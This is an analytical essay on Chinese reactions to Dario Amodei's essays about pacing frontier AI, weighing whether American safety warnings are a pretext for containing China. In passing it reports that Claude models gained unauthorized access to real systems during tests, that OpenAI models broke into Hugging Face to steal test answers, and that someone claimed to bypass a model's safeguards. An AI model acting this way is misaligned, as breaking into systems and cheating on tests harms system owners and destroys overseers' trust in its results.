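Global Times consulted three Chinese specialists for its news report on the essay, and they mostly discussed Anthropic's business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap and capable Chinese open models were challenging the company's closed ones. In Xiao's view, Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese access to American models to protect his company's advantage. Xiao takes the dangers of AI seriously elsewhere, and so shares some of Amodei's fears while criticizing his remedy.

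Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, questioned the warning. Liu said that technology companies have strong reasons to present AI as more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. If the public believes that AI will decide the future of civilization, an AI company looks like strategic infrastructure, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. Companies would have these reasons even if they had no interest in containing China. But Liu said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

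Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and trying to slow China down. But rivals often negotiate while competing. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the arms control talks of the 1970s. Xiang's criticism is more convincing as a prediction that Beijing will refuse to cooperate.

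Much of the suspicion in the article came from the West. The reporter quoted the BBC as saying that observers thought the essay was about consolidating control over AI, and The Atlantic as saying that critics dismissed it as a marketing pitch or a way for established companies to keep others out. Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, said Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power with Anthropic. These critics suspected Amodei of seeking an advantage over everyone, including other American companies.

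The article also shortened a quotation from Amodei. It reported that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which sounds as if he thought China led the world. In the Associated Press version, he called it "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The cut removed both the insult and the comparison with other autocracies.

A second Global Times report, by Chen, gives good reasons to think the danger is real. It mentions four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, and OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Chen also quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold other countries back.

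Xin warned about what governance could become, and the warning applies even if everyone involved is sincere, because a limit on new models can favor whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Xin also thought that competition with China was pushing safety aside in American policy. That is hard to reconcile with safety being the main disguise for the race, unless Xin meant different Americans in each case. The claim that safety was being pushed aside was mostly about politicians, and Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both just put the lead over China ahead of regulation.

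### Sincere about the danger, hostile to China

Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a huge online following, took a different position from his old newspaper. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make a frontier AI slowdown into a cage for China's AI development"), Hu (2026) writes that he believes Amodei wants to remove the risk by slowing down. But he sees a second aim, which he calls "open" and "strong", of using the slowdown to hold China back. He describes this with a Chinese idiom about hitting two birds with one arrow.

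Hu takes the risks seriously. He reports that nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, keeps it on a separate computer so it cannot steal passwords. He thinks trouble inside the American labs forced Amodei to speak out. He also argues that American companies need China to slow down because Chinese models are only three to six months behind, cost much less and already have many uses across the economy. His estimate of the gap would leave the United States even less time to spend on safety than Wang's would.

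Hu's reading fits the essay better than the editorial's because it does not require Amodei to be hiding anything. Hu goes too far when he claims to know about the "dark things" in Amodei's heart, but his point about the two aims does not depend on that claim. A reader can accept the point while disagreeing with Hu about which aim is stronger.

Other Chinese writers accepted the danger while distrusting Amodei. In DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, the columnist She Zongming compares advanced AI to a secret martial arts manual in a famous Chinese novel. In the novel, the master Wang Chongyang wins the manual in a contest, locks it away, and forbids even his own students to use it. She Zongming finds the fears about AI well founded but argues that Amodei cannot play Wang's part, because Wang did not make his living by selling the manual, and the rival schools accepted him as a judge.

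Some people in the industry had similar doubts. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely shared blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on September 13. Liu expects AI to match him at his own specialized programming within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He fears that a few companies will control the best AI and leave everyone else with weak versions, and he especially does not want Anthropic to be in control. He shows no sign of thinking that Americans invented the danger.

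### Arms control instead of the Manhattan Project

The Global Times editorial, Chen's report, Hu's column and Guo's statement mention neither the 2024 recommendation nor the Manhattan Project. Neither was needed, since Amodei's recent essay contained both the warning and the wish to stay ahead. The nuclear comparisons in the Chinese commentary are mostly about controlling the bomb.

Li Yuhua (2026), in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”*, discusses Amodei's comparison of an AI speed limit to the US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. The title refers to the Hongmen banquet, an ancient feast at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. Li sees the invitation to slow down as a trap. If China accepts, it may have to submit to tests, monitoring of its computing power and outside inspection under rules modeled on American industry standards. If it refuses, Americans can accuse it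 of neglecting global safety.

The worry about standards is reasonable, because whoever writes a test can decide what counts as passing. But any serious agreement would need inspections, and China could help design them. Li Yuhua's argument is a better reason to negotiate over the rules than to stay away.

The comparison with the strategic arms talks also shows a weakness in Amodei's plan. The first agreement, signed in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States and did not require it to accept permanent inferiority. Amodei wants to widen the American lead before reaching an agreement, so he would be asking China to accept worse terms than the Soviet Union got.

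The Gongfu Caijing column instead uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a comparison. It says that some physicists called for a halt when nuclear weapons appeared, and that the number of nuclear powers has since grown from five to nine despite the treaty. The writer concludes that people who install brakes always intend them for someone else. The count is right, but nine is a better result than it sounds, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there could be between 15 and 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

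### Xie Hui on double standards

On September 30, the state-run site China.com.cn published *“中国AI威胁论”：借安全之名行排他之实* (Xie, 2026). The title accuses people who warn of a Chinese AI threat of excluding others in the name of 安全, by which Xie Hui mostly means security. The article is about claims that China is dangerous, although its title sounds like the pretext charge. Xie mentions Amodei only briefly and spends most of the article on a Reuters report about Chinese humanoid robots and their possible military uses.

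Xie argues that a robot that can run, box and carry loads is still far from being a soldier, and notes that Reuters itself found no evidence of armed humanoids in Chinese combat units. Reuters said in the same report that the US Army is studying military humanoids. Xie also cites Anthropic's work with American security agencies and Trump's announcement on September 19 that he planned to create an "AI force". Xie writes that Americans call such work innovation or defense when their own side does it, but treat similar Chinese work as a threat. Xie asks whether people should judge a technology's risk by how it is used or by who has it.

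Amodei's answer is that it matters who has the technology, because he trusts democracies with it more than autocracies. To show a double standard, Xie would have to argue that political systems are irrelevant to the risk, or that Amodei ignores abuses by democracies. The second would be difficult because Amodei's January essay also warns about those abuses.

Xie is more persuasive about how the security argument can reinforce itself. People cite security to justify restrictions on China, and efforts to enforce those restrictions then make security a more useful argument. If catching up is enough to make a country a threat, only China falling behind would reassure Washington. Amodei is open to this objection when he treats a Chinese lead as a danger in itself.

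Xie works at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, so the article is some evidence of what people near the ministry were thinking, but it is a signed opinion piece by a junior researcher. Xie accepts that military AI poses dangers and wants the major powers to discuss human control, accidents and miscalculation. Xie does not mention the Manhattan Project or the 2024 recommendation.

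### Whether both American camps want to contain China

By mid-September, some Chinese writers had extended the charge against Amodei to both sides of the American debate. The headline of the Guancha article means roughly that Americans have to drag China into it whether or not they put the brakes on AI. Li Yuhua argues that both camps want to stay ahead of China, though they disagree about how fast to develop AI. In Li's account, Trump treats that lead as a political line that nobody may cross, and Amodei is willing to slow down for safety only if China cannot close the gap.

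American politicians had made statements that supported this claim. When reporters asked Trump about a slowdown, he replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

These statements show that both camps want the United States to be ahead. Containment goes further and means acting to slow China down. Amodei asks for that, but the evidence about his opponents is mixed. The Trump administration had turned against tighter chip controls, which would be odd if its main aim were to hold China back. Li Yuhua also describes motives that have little to do with China, such as that Musk wants time to catch up and OpenAI needs relief from the cost of data centers.

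The two camps also accuse each other of helping China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump, so not everyone who wants to contain China sees the slowdown as a way to do it. This counts against the Chinese claim even if Leavy is wrong about the plan's effects, because the claim is about what Americans want.

The claim does not describe other participants in the debate well. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. The Center for American Progress wanted the administration to hold serious talks with China about pacing. Even Hu notes that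 Sam Altman, who supported the slowdown, had not publicly attacked Chinese open models.

*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to work with China but criticizes his language. The writer cites research suggesting that harsh descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. If so, Amodei's rhetoric may be undermining the cooperation he wants.

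The broader claim is also untestable if its supporters count an American refusal to slow down as containment and an American offer to slow down as a trap. They would need to say what they would accept as contrary evidence. Good candidates would be an offer of equal limits on both countries before the American lead grew, an offer to exchange access to chips for inspections, or an American slowdown that used up part of the lead without any Chinese concession. The looser version of Amodei's condition would allow such a slowdown.

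### The November essay

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates his international aim as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China to report AI incidents, but repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese critic could therefore make the same objection as in September.

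But the November essay is mainly about American law. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace frontier development. These laws would constrain Anthropic and its American competitors but would not directly slow a Chinese company. They might still help Anthropic against smaller American rivals that could not afford to comply, so the commercial version of the charge is more plausible than the version about China.

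Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by then, as Amodei had promised in September. That is some evidence that he meant what he wrote, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei would have little reason to reassure readers like this if he were exaggerating the danger to impress investors or justify controls on China.

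## Whether a plan to race shows that safety warnings are a pretext

When Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times reported, its editorial writers had a single text in front of them that contained both the warning and the wish to stay ahead. A critic who starts from the Commission's 2024 recommendation has only the wish to stay ahead, and needs an argument to get from there to a verdict on the warnings. No Chinese writer discussed so far sets that argument out in full, but it would have to go roughly like this:

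1. Americans say that advanced AI is dangerous.
2. Americans propose to build it before anyone else.
3. People who really feared it would not race to build it.
4. So the warnings serve another end, which is to keep the American lead.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. They suggest that the people who warn are not afraid, but leave open what those people want instead, which could be money. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an attack on Anthropic's May policy paper in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that it is. The reporters note that Anthropic advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year. They also cite a comparison in which its models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. They conclude that the company wants Washington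 to weaken its cheaper competitors. That may be so, but a sincere company with expensive models would also profit from controls that weakened its competitors, so the profit does not show whether Anthropic is sincere.

A warning can also be true even if it is insincere. The best example is an incident Amodei cited in September, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and told the police, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. A reader who distrusts everything American AI developers say about danger still has Hugging Face's account.

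### Whether the same people warn and race

The argument fails if "Americans" means one group in the first premise and another in the second. The commissioners proposed a race and issued no warning. Many of the people who do issue warnings, such as Tegmark, opposed the proposal because of the danger. In Obsolete, Lovely compared the commissioners' claims about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians said that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Lovely also complained that the United States was the only superpower with an official body calling for a militarized race to superintelligence with no plan for controlling the result. Critics like these see the danger as a reason to call off the race, so their warnings would be a very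 poor pretext for racing.

A skeptic in Beijing can answer that a foreign government has to deal with American policy, whatever the critics of that policy think. If some Americans warn about safety while others race, and China still faces chip controls and record American spending on data centers, the warnings have not restrained anyone. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) gives this answer some support. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes "breakaway" technological dominance as the default ambition of many American leaders, though he doubts that either country can achieve it.

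This is a good reason for Beijing to plan for a race but a poor reason to call the warnings insincere, because many people shaped the policy for different reasons, and it has no single motive. The skeptic could say instead that American officials exploit other people's sincere warnings. That would be a real pretext, and it can be checked, because officials who used the danger as a cover would cite it when they asked for controls or money. But when Trump, Treasury Secretary Bessent and House Speaker Johnson discussed a slowdown in September 2026, they openly cited keeping the lead over China as a reason against it, so they had little need to disguise that aim.

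The skeptic's better answer is that some authors, including Aschenbrenner and Amodei, both warn about AI and want to race to build it. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's September essay. Pointing out that other Americans disagree doesn't answer the skeptic about these authors, so the argument depends on whether a person can fear a technology and still race to build it.

### Whether fear rules out racing

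The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that a person can sincerely fear a technology and still push to build it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Szilard pushed for the American program because he was terrified that Hitler would get the bomb. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organized a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

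The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is coming whatever they do, and that the Chinese government would handle it worse than the American one, has a reason to want the United States to build it first. They may also believe a lead would give the United States more time to work on safety. Their warnings could be sincere even if all of these beliefs are wrong.

A skeptic can use the same history. Gwern points out in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the Manhattan Project continued even after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, which made the aim of beating Hitler to the bomb irrelevant. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. A race that starts from sincere fear of a rival can therefore continue after the fear is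 gone. Asking Americans who want to race China what they would have to learn about China in order to stop is more revealing than asking why they started.

The other reply from Beijing is that American motives make no difference to the people harmed. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips is no better off because the American who wrote the rule sincerely feared extinction. This is right about the harm, and a planner deciding how much to spend on Chinese chip factories can ignore American motives almost completely. But a negotiator has to consider them, because an American who wants only to keep the lead over China will refuse any limit that would end that lead, however good the inspections are. An American who fears AI and distrusts China should accept a limit if China's compliance can be verified. If Beijing treats the second kind of American like the first, it will pass up agreements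 it could have had.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a proposal to race should change someone's mind. The probabilities in this example are invented, and only how they interact matters.

Suppose that a Chinese analyst is considering a group of Americans who warn about AI. The analyst starts at even odds between two explanations. Either the warnings are a pretext, or the Americans sincerely fear AI and also distrust China. The analyst thinks that people using a pretext would propose a race with probability 0.8, and that sincere people who distrust China would do so with probability 0.6. The group then proposes a race. The analyst's belief that the warnings are a pretext becomes

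(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 57%.

The proposal has barely moved it, because both kinds of people would probably have made it.

Now suppose the analyst never considers that the Americans might distrust China. The only alternative to a pretext is then that they fear AI and are willing to cooperate. Such people would seldom propose a race, say with probability 0.1, so the probability of a pretext becomes 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. The Americans have acted the same way as before, and the analyst is much surer of a pretext only because the analysis omits a plausible alternative.

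The two calculations also leave out the possibility that the fear and the wish to dominate are both real, as Hu Xijin thought they were in Amodei's case. The next table includes that possibility and starts with each explanation equally likely.

| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of proposing a race | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext: a wish to dominate and no fear | 25% | 0.8 | 35% |
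| Fear, with distrust of China | 25% | 0.6 | 26% |
| Fear, with willingness to cooperate | 25% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Fear and a wish to dominate | 25% | 0.8 | 35% |

The analyst's belief that the Americans want to dominate (the first and last rows combined) rises from 50% to about 70%, while the belief that they are afraid falls from 75% to about 65%. On these numbers, a race proposal is decent evidence of ambition and weak evidence against fear. A skeptic could object that giving the four rows equal starting probabilities favors fear, which appears in three of them. But if the pretext explanation starts at 50% and the other three share the rest, it rises only to about 62%, which is still far from proof.

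If a race proposal raises a skeptic's belief that safety warnings are a pretext, the absence of one must lower it. In the first calculation, the probability of seeing no race proposal would have been 0.2 if the warnings were a pretext and 0.4 if the fear was sincere, so belief in a pretext would have dropped to a third. Some Chinese commentators ignore this. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes several who attribute both American calls for a slowdown and American refusals to slow down to a wish to preserve dominance. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

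One of Qi's experts, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction. Ma said that none of the companies would really slow down, because each wants its rivals to do so while it carries on. The prediction would be wrong if a company slowed down when its rivals had not.

Ma is asking for the right kind of evidence. Insincere people can issue warnings as easily as sincere ones, but restraint that requires the American side to give something up is harder to fake. Suppose the analyst who puts the probability of a pretext at 57% sees Americans accept a limit that requires a real sacrifice, and judges this three times as likely from sincere people as from people using a pretext. The probability of a pretext falls to about 31%. If the limit turns out to require almost no sacrifice, and the ratio is only six to five, it falls only to about 53%. Most of the disagreement about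 the following cases is therefore about how much the Americans gave up.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

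More than a thousand people who build advanced AI for a living said in the letter that they were afraid of where it was going, which contradicts the premise that people who fear it would not race. They wrote that they carried on because each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They also did not ask for export controls, a wider lead or any measure against China. People using a safety scare as cover for holding China back would probably have asked for at least one of these.

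Several of them wanted to avoid a race. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that a mechanism for coordination could begin with just the United States and China. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared that no nation would win an international race to the bottom. The commissioners had compared the race to the Manhattan Project to recommend it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a third OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, made the same comparison to warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

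But the signatories did not promise to slow down, resign or refuse any work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the ones he had talked to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. A skeptic in Beijing could add that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Altman, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result, so the staff were hardly defying their employers. The international effort would also have the US government behind it. Shortly before the letter came out, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", an accusation that American companies mostly aim at Chinese laboratories. The skeptic could also point out that most employees did not sign. According to a count in Mowshowitz's newsletter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at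 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind.

The low percentages matter less than they seem to, since people fail to sign letters for many reasons and the most senior researchers signed at much higher rates. A stronger objection is that signing required little sacrifice. The letter shows that fear is common among the people building these systems, but not how much they would give up because of it.

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training that month, Axios reports, and the company told Fortune that it had deactivated and encrypted the more advanced of the two models involved. OpenAI's rivals had not agreed to stop, so the pause counts against Ma's prediction. A skeptic could answer that any company whose product had just hacked another firm would stop to find out why, if only for fear of lawsuits. Outsiders also do not know how much training stopped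 or for how long.

### Laws that bind American companies

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates California's law to September 2025 and New York's to December 2025. All three laws set transparency, safety and reporting requirements for large developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois also makes these developers pay an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

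NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes how this came about. New York's legislators had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was removed from their law during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, three technology trade groups fought the bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The requirements don't restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, and they make developers plan for risks that include losing control of an AI system, which a skeptic thinks Americans only pretend to fear.

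The law is a better test than the letter because companies cannot back out of it when it becomes inconvenient, but it still requires little of them. Developers face no audits until 2028, and the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own published safety plan, not whether the plan is good. A company with a vague plan will have little trouble complying.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, researchers at Fudan University, discuss Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing of powerful models in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that because Anthropic already does expensive safety testing, a law requiring it of everyone would cost Anthropic little and its competitors a lot. The law would also, they argue, make Anthropic look responsible to investors before a possible sale of shares. They write that safety claims and commercial interests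 "can reinforce each other", but do not conclude that the safety claims are fake.

Their point about costs is generally right, so Anthropic's support for such laws is weaker evidence than the same support from a company with no safety testing. They overstate the harm to small startups and universities, because Amodei's rule would apply only above a threshold of computing power, and the Illinois law covers only large developers. The trade groups' opposition also suggests that much of the industry expected the law to impose some costs.

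A federal law could bind the companies more tightly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a skeptic could say that the companies might escape the audits in Illinois by supporting it. If Congress gives the government power to stop an American release, and the government uses it when a Chinese rival is close behind, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the state laws that the safety warnings are not a pretext.

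### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Washington stopped an American release in June 2026 without any new law. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a license before it gave any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for all customers to comply. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

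The government shut down the best product of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, which looks like evidence that could refute the pretext charge. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions risked slowing American innovation and handing Chinese competitors a victory. If the government cared only about America's lead, it would have had good reason to leave Anthropic alone.

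The details make it weaker. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter, which Reuters obtained, cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. So the officials feared what foreigners might do with the models. Someone can share that fear without believing that AI might escape human control, which is what the warnings in Amodei's essays and the employees' letter are mostly about.

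A skeptic in Beijing would also notice that the order applied to foreigners. Americans would have kept access to the models if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign, and a government trying to keep the best AI for its own country would have written much the same order. Bove (2026) reports that when the department restored access, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use that word for making a system do what its developers intend, so a Chinese critic could quote Lutnick as strong evidence that American safety language serves national interests.

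American observers did not agree on the motive either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons, and that some people suspected it of singling out Anthropic after their dispute over military uses. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were seriously frightened by the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). If Americans who follow these matters closely could not tell whether the government acted from fear, spite or a wish to keep the models at home, an analyst in Beijing should not treat the order as strong evidence of any of these motives.

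Anthropic did not choose to withdraw the models. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the administration had first asked the company to pause the release and failed to persuade it. Afterward Anthropic argued that the reported weakness was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing anything new. Yao and Guo think Anthropic was protecting its reputation. A harsher critic could say that the company describes AI in general as very dangerous but treats its own products as safe.

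That criticism has some force, because people using danger as a pretext would behave this way. But so would sincere people who thought the government had got the facts wrong. Anthropic also repeated in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, when it had every reason to complain about government power. This makes its position more consistent than the critic allows, though the evidence is again only what Anthropic said.

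Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) does not suggest any hidden motive, though state media could have adopted the skeptical reading. The story gives the dates and the company's explanation, and mentions national security concerns as the basis for the order.

Later American restrictions are even harder for Beijing to assess. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a "voluntary" framework for powerful models that the administration reportedly finalized in early August but declined to publish. American companies may be accepting real limits under the framework, but Beijing cannot see them, so they give it little evidence that American safety warnings are sincere.

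### The same charge against China

Some Americans make the same charge against China. The commissioners suspected in 2024 that Beijing offered talks on shared dangers in order to slow American competition. Their full argument would be that Chinese leaders warn about AI while Chinese companies build it as fast as they can, that people who feared AI would not build it that way, and that the warnings must therefore be tactical.

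The same objections apply to the American argument that Chinese safety warnings are a pretext. A vice premier who warns about reckless competition does not decide what DeepSeek releases. A Chinese official may also fear AI but distrust the United States, and so want China to keep up for much the same reason that Aschenbrenner wants America to stay ahead. The American argument is also weaker, because there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI.

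Chinese calls for restraint are still weak evidence of sincerity, because China is behind. If the leading American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have time to catch up, so Beijing would benefit from a slowdown whether or not it feared AI, as long as the terms did not keep China in second place. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders would call for global rules with probability 0.8 if they were only being tactical and 0.7 if they were sincere. An American who began at even odds and heard such a call should then think it about 53% likely that the leaders were being tactical. Lovely makes a similar point in Obsolete, warning that world leaders have a reason to exaggerate how cooperative they are.

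Tactical benefits do not prove bad faith, though, as Drexel's own examples show. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Drexel writes that it was also a public relations victory for the United States and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Later arms control talks limited the number of weapons while letting the United States gain an advantage in their quality. Drexel wants Washington to look for similar advantages in controls on AI. An American who admires Eisenhower for combining these motives cannot treat the same combination in Xi Jinping as proof that Chinese proposals are a trick.

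Officials' private views are better evidence, because officials have less reason to perform in private. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that China promotes open AI to the world but privately fears Mythos, a closed American model it cannot use. The head of China's Ministry of State Security also called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, according to the Associated Press. The fear is probably real, but fear of an American model that can break into Chinese computers is at least as much about the United States as about AI, just as Lutnick's letter was largely about Chinese and Russian spies.

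Rules that burden Chinese companies would be better evidence of sincere concern about safety if they addressed the risk of losing control of AI. Drexel notes that Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". Complying takes work, but the rule protects the Communist Party from its critics and does little to protect anyone from a system that escapes control. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese company kept a powerful model closed because its own tests had found it dangerous. That would be a considerable sacrifice, since China competes on "cost, openness and distribution", according to JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi. An American skeptic could still say that the company was keeping its best model from foreigners, as a Chinese skeptic can say about Washington's order in June.

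## What the charge was used to support in Chinese policy and diplomacy

Chinese writers who criticize the American AI race usually also recommend policies. They want Washington to lift its export controls, and they want China to rely on its own technology, publish its models for anyone to use, help poorer countries adopt AI, and settle global rules at the United Nations. Hardly any of this depends on the pretext charge. For example, a country that expects to lose its suppliers should build its own chips whatever the suppliers' motives. Most policy texts therefore make the simpler claim that the United States wants to dominate AI.

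### Policies older than the Commission's proposal

All five policies were in place before the Commission proposed an AGI program in November 2024.

| Policy | Earlier start | Link to American aims |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing export controls | October 2022, when Washington first restricted advanced chips broadly | Direct, since the complaint is about the controls |
| Self-reliance | 2014, when the state set up its first big chip fund | Scholars draw it, but Xi has given another reason |
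| Open models | 2023, when Alibaba began releasing its Qwen models | Scholars draw it, but companies also want users |
| Help for developing countries | September 2024, when China presented a training plan at the UN | Scholars draw it |
| Rules through the UN | October 2023, in the Global AI Governance Initiative | Official, in the same document |

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative 13 months before the Commission reported. In it, China objected to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development, without naming the United States. From the start, China combined this official complaint about American motives with safety demands. It asked for AI to stay under human control, for tests that grade systems by risk, and for UN discussions about a new international body.

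Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, the Tongji University scholars who wrote about the second Trump term in October 2025, give the most detailed account of self-reliance. They expect the two countries to keep separating their technology, so they think China has moved from coping with the blockade to building a complete AI industry of its own. Their evidence includes a national AI fund from January 2025, an alliance of nearly ten chip and model companies that want common standards, and a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in April 2025. They point out that Washington was discussing whether to blacklist DeepSeek at the time of the speech. But in the sentence they quote, Xi calls for self-reliance because AI is changing quickly and does not mention the United States, so the timing may be a coincidence.

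The chip controls are a much better documented cause. Lu and Cai Yue recount that in April 2025 the US government all but banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. In July it allowed the sales again in return for about 15% of the revenue. A Chinese company would have wanted a domestic supplier after either decision. The reversal also supports the suspicion that American officials have commercial aims, but those officials were not the people warning about runaway AI.

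### Open models and poorer countries

Lu and Cai Yue recommend open models partly as a way around the controls. Code and model weights can be shared over the internet, so an embargo on hardware cannot stop people abroad from using a Chinese model. This is only a partial solution, because training the model still takes chips.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University discusses the same idea in a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai thinks Washington's greatest fear is that its pressure will turn a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest over a global system of open ones. But Cai is more cautious than most Chinese writers on the subject about the benefits of pressure for China. Cai says that costs rise before substitutes arrive, and that the gap may become permanent if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work.

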